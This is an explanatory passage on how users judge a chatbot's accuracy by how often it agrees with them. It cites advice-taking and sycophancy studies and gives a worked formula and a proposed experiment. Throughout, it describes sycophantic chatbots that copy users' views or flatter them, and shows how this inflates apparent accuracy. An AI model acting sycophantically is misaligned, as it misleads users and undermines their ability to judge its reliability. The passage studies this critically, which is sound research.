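When people don't learn the outcomes, they can still judge an adviser by how often it agrees with them. Pescetelli and Yeung (2018) show in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* that this works reasonably well if the adviser forms its opinions independently. In their first experiment, 46 people judged 500 times which of two boxes contained more dots, and were right about 71% of the time. After each judgement, they heard from one of four virtual advisers, two of which were right 80% of the time and two 60%.

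Half of the participants got feedback after every trial. On average, people trusted the more accurate advisers more, and the researchers found no significant difference between those who got feedback and those who didn't. The evidence from the group without feedback is weaker on its own, because although the accurate advisers influenced their answers more, the difference in their trust ratings fell just short of significance.

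Agreement is informative here because two people who are usually right will usually agree. If the judge is right with probability a and an independent adviser with probability b, they agree at a rate of

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

In this experiment, participants would agree with the better advisers about 62% of the time and with the worse ones about 54%. Someone who knows their own accuracy can turn the formula around and estimate the adviser's:

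b = (agreement rate − (1 − a)) / (2a − 1)

But the formula assumes that the adviser doesn't copy. For the user in the worked example, who is right 70% of the time, it gives these results:

| Chatbot | Actual accuracy | Agreement with user | Accuracy inferred from agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 85% | 64% | 85% |
| 20% bias | 82% | 71% | 103% |
| Always agrees | 70% | 100% | 175% |

A chatbot that was always right would agree with this user exactly when the user was right, which is 70% of the time. The biased chatbot agrees slightly more often, so its agreement rate makes it look better than a chatbot that is always right. Few people would do this calculation, but anyone who trusts chatbots more when they agree more often would also rank these three in the wrong order.

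Pescetelli and Yeung suggest that people refine the rule by giving more weight to agreement when they are more confident. If a participant is 90% sure and the adviser agrees, they can treat the adviser as 90% likely to be right. If the adviser disagrees, they can treat it as 10% likely to be right. This lets people discover that an adviser is more accurate than they are, but it doesn't protect them from a sycophant, because agreement earns more credit than disagreement whenever the user is more than 50% sure. On questions where the user is 90% sure, the unbiased chatbot would earn an average credit of 72% and the biased one 76%.

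The researchers warn that any rule based on agreement overrates advisers who share the judge's mistakes. In later experiments, where the advisers' judgements were no longer independent of the participants', trust without feedback differed predictably from trust with feedback. A chatbot that copies the user is an extreme case, because it shares every mistake the user makes.

This may also explain why participants in the study by Jones and colleagues learned so little without feedback. All the advisers agreed with them equally often, so agreement couldn't help them tell a good adviser from a bad one. In everyday chats, agreement can be a clue to an adviser's quality, but a sycophantic chatbot makes that clue misleading.

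Agreement is more revealing when the user is only guessing. If the user's guesses are right half the time, an unbiased chatbot, which is equally accurate whether the user is right or wrong, should agree with half of them. The chatbot in the worked example would agree with 60%. But detecting that difference with 80% power takes about 194 guesses, and a user is unlikely to keep an accurate count of that many in their head.

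### Trust, manner and obvious flattery

Users also judge a chatbot by its manner, which can favour sycophancy. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) compared the default GPT-5.4-mini with versions instructed to put accuracy first, be mildly agreeable or be strongly agreeable. On questions where a simulated user stated a view, the default version agreed 72% of the time, the accuracy-first version 55% and the strongly agreeable version 90%. When a simulated user repeatedly argued for wrong answers, the default version was right 60% of the time, the accuracy-first version 82% and the strongly agreeable version 9%.

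About 400 people then each used one of the versions, either to discuss policy questions, such as whether a four-day week should become standard, or to get feedback on emails they had written. Participants found the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, and less trustworthy than the default. Those who discussed policy had no outcome to judge it by, so their ratings probably reflect how the conversation felt.

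More agreement didn't always increase trust. Naveed and Fain found no significant difference in these ratings between the default version and the two agreeable ones, perhaps because the default already agreed so often. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophancy reduced trust in a chatbot that was also very friendly, because people found it insincere. Some students in Bo and colleagues' study also treated an upbeat, agreeable tone as a warning sign.

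A user may notice gushing praise but miss agreement in a neutral tone. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, 7% of participants who used a sycophantic model described it as objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who used a non-sycophantic one. A chatbot can stop the flattery that makes some users suspicious and still copy their views.

### Memory against a written log

None of these studies tested whether people who keep a written log estimate agreement bias better than people who rely on memory. A log would probably help, because it preserves the user's exact view and the unremarkable cases in which the user was right, which are easy to forget. Users who rely on memory can probably also excuse their own mistakes more easily.

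Even a user with perfect memory would need verified outcomes, since the ideal Bayesian user in simulations by Chandra and colleagues was still sometimes misled. Keeping a log can also fail if the user looks through it for striking examples instead of calculating the two agreement rates.

An experiment could separate these effects with a chatbot programmed to copy the user's view on a random 20% of questions. Everyone would answer the same questions and learn the same outcomes. One group would rely on memory, another would keep a log, and a third would keep a log and learn the formula for s. Everyone would then estimate how often the chatbot had copied them. If the third group estimated this more accurately than the second, keeping a log would not be enough by itself.

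With 50 questions, even a perfect log would give an estimate with a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so the researchers would have to compare group averages. Suppose that relying on memory lowered the average estimate by 10 points and that individual estimates had a standard deviation of 20 points. Detecting that difference with 80% power would take about 63 people in each group. A single session would probably understate the advantage of a log, because participants would have to remember their views for only about an hour, while a real user might have to remember them for months.
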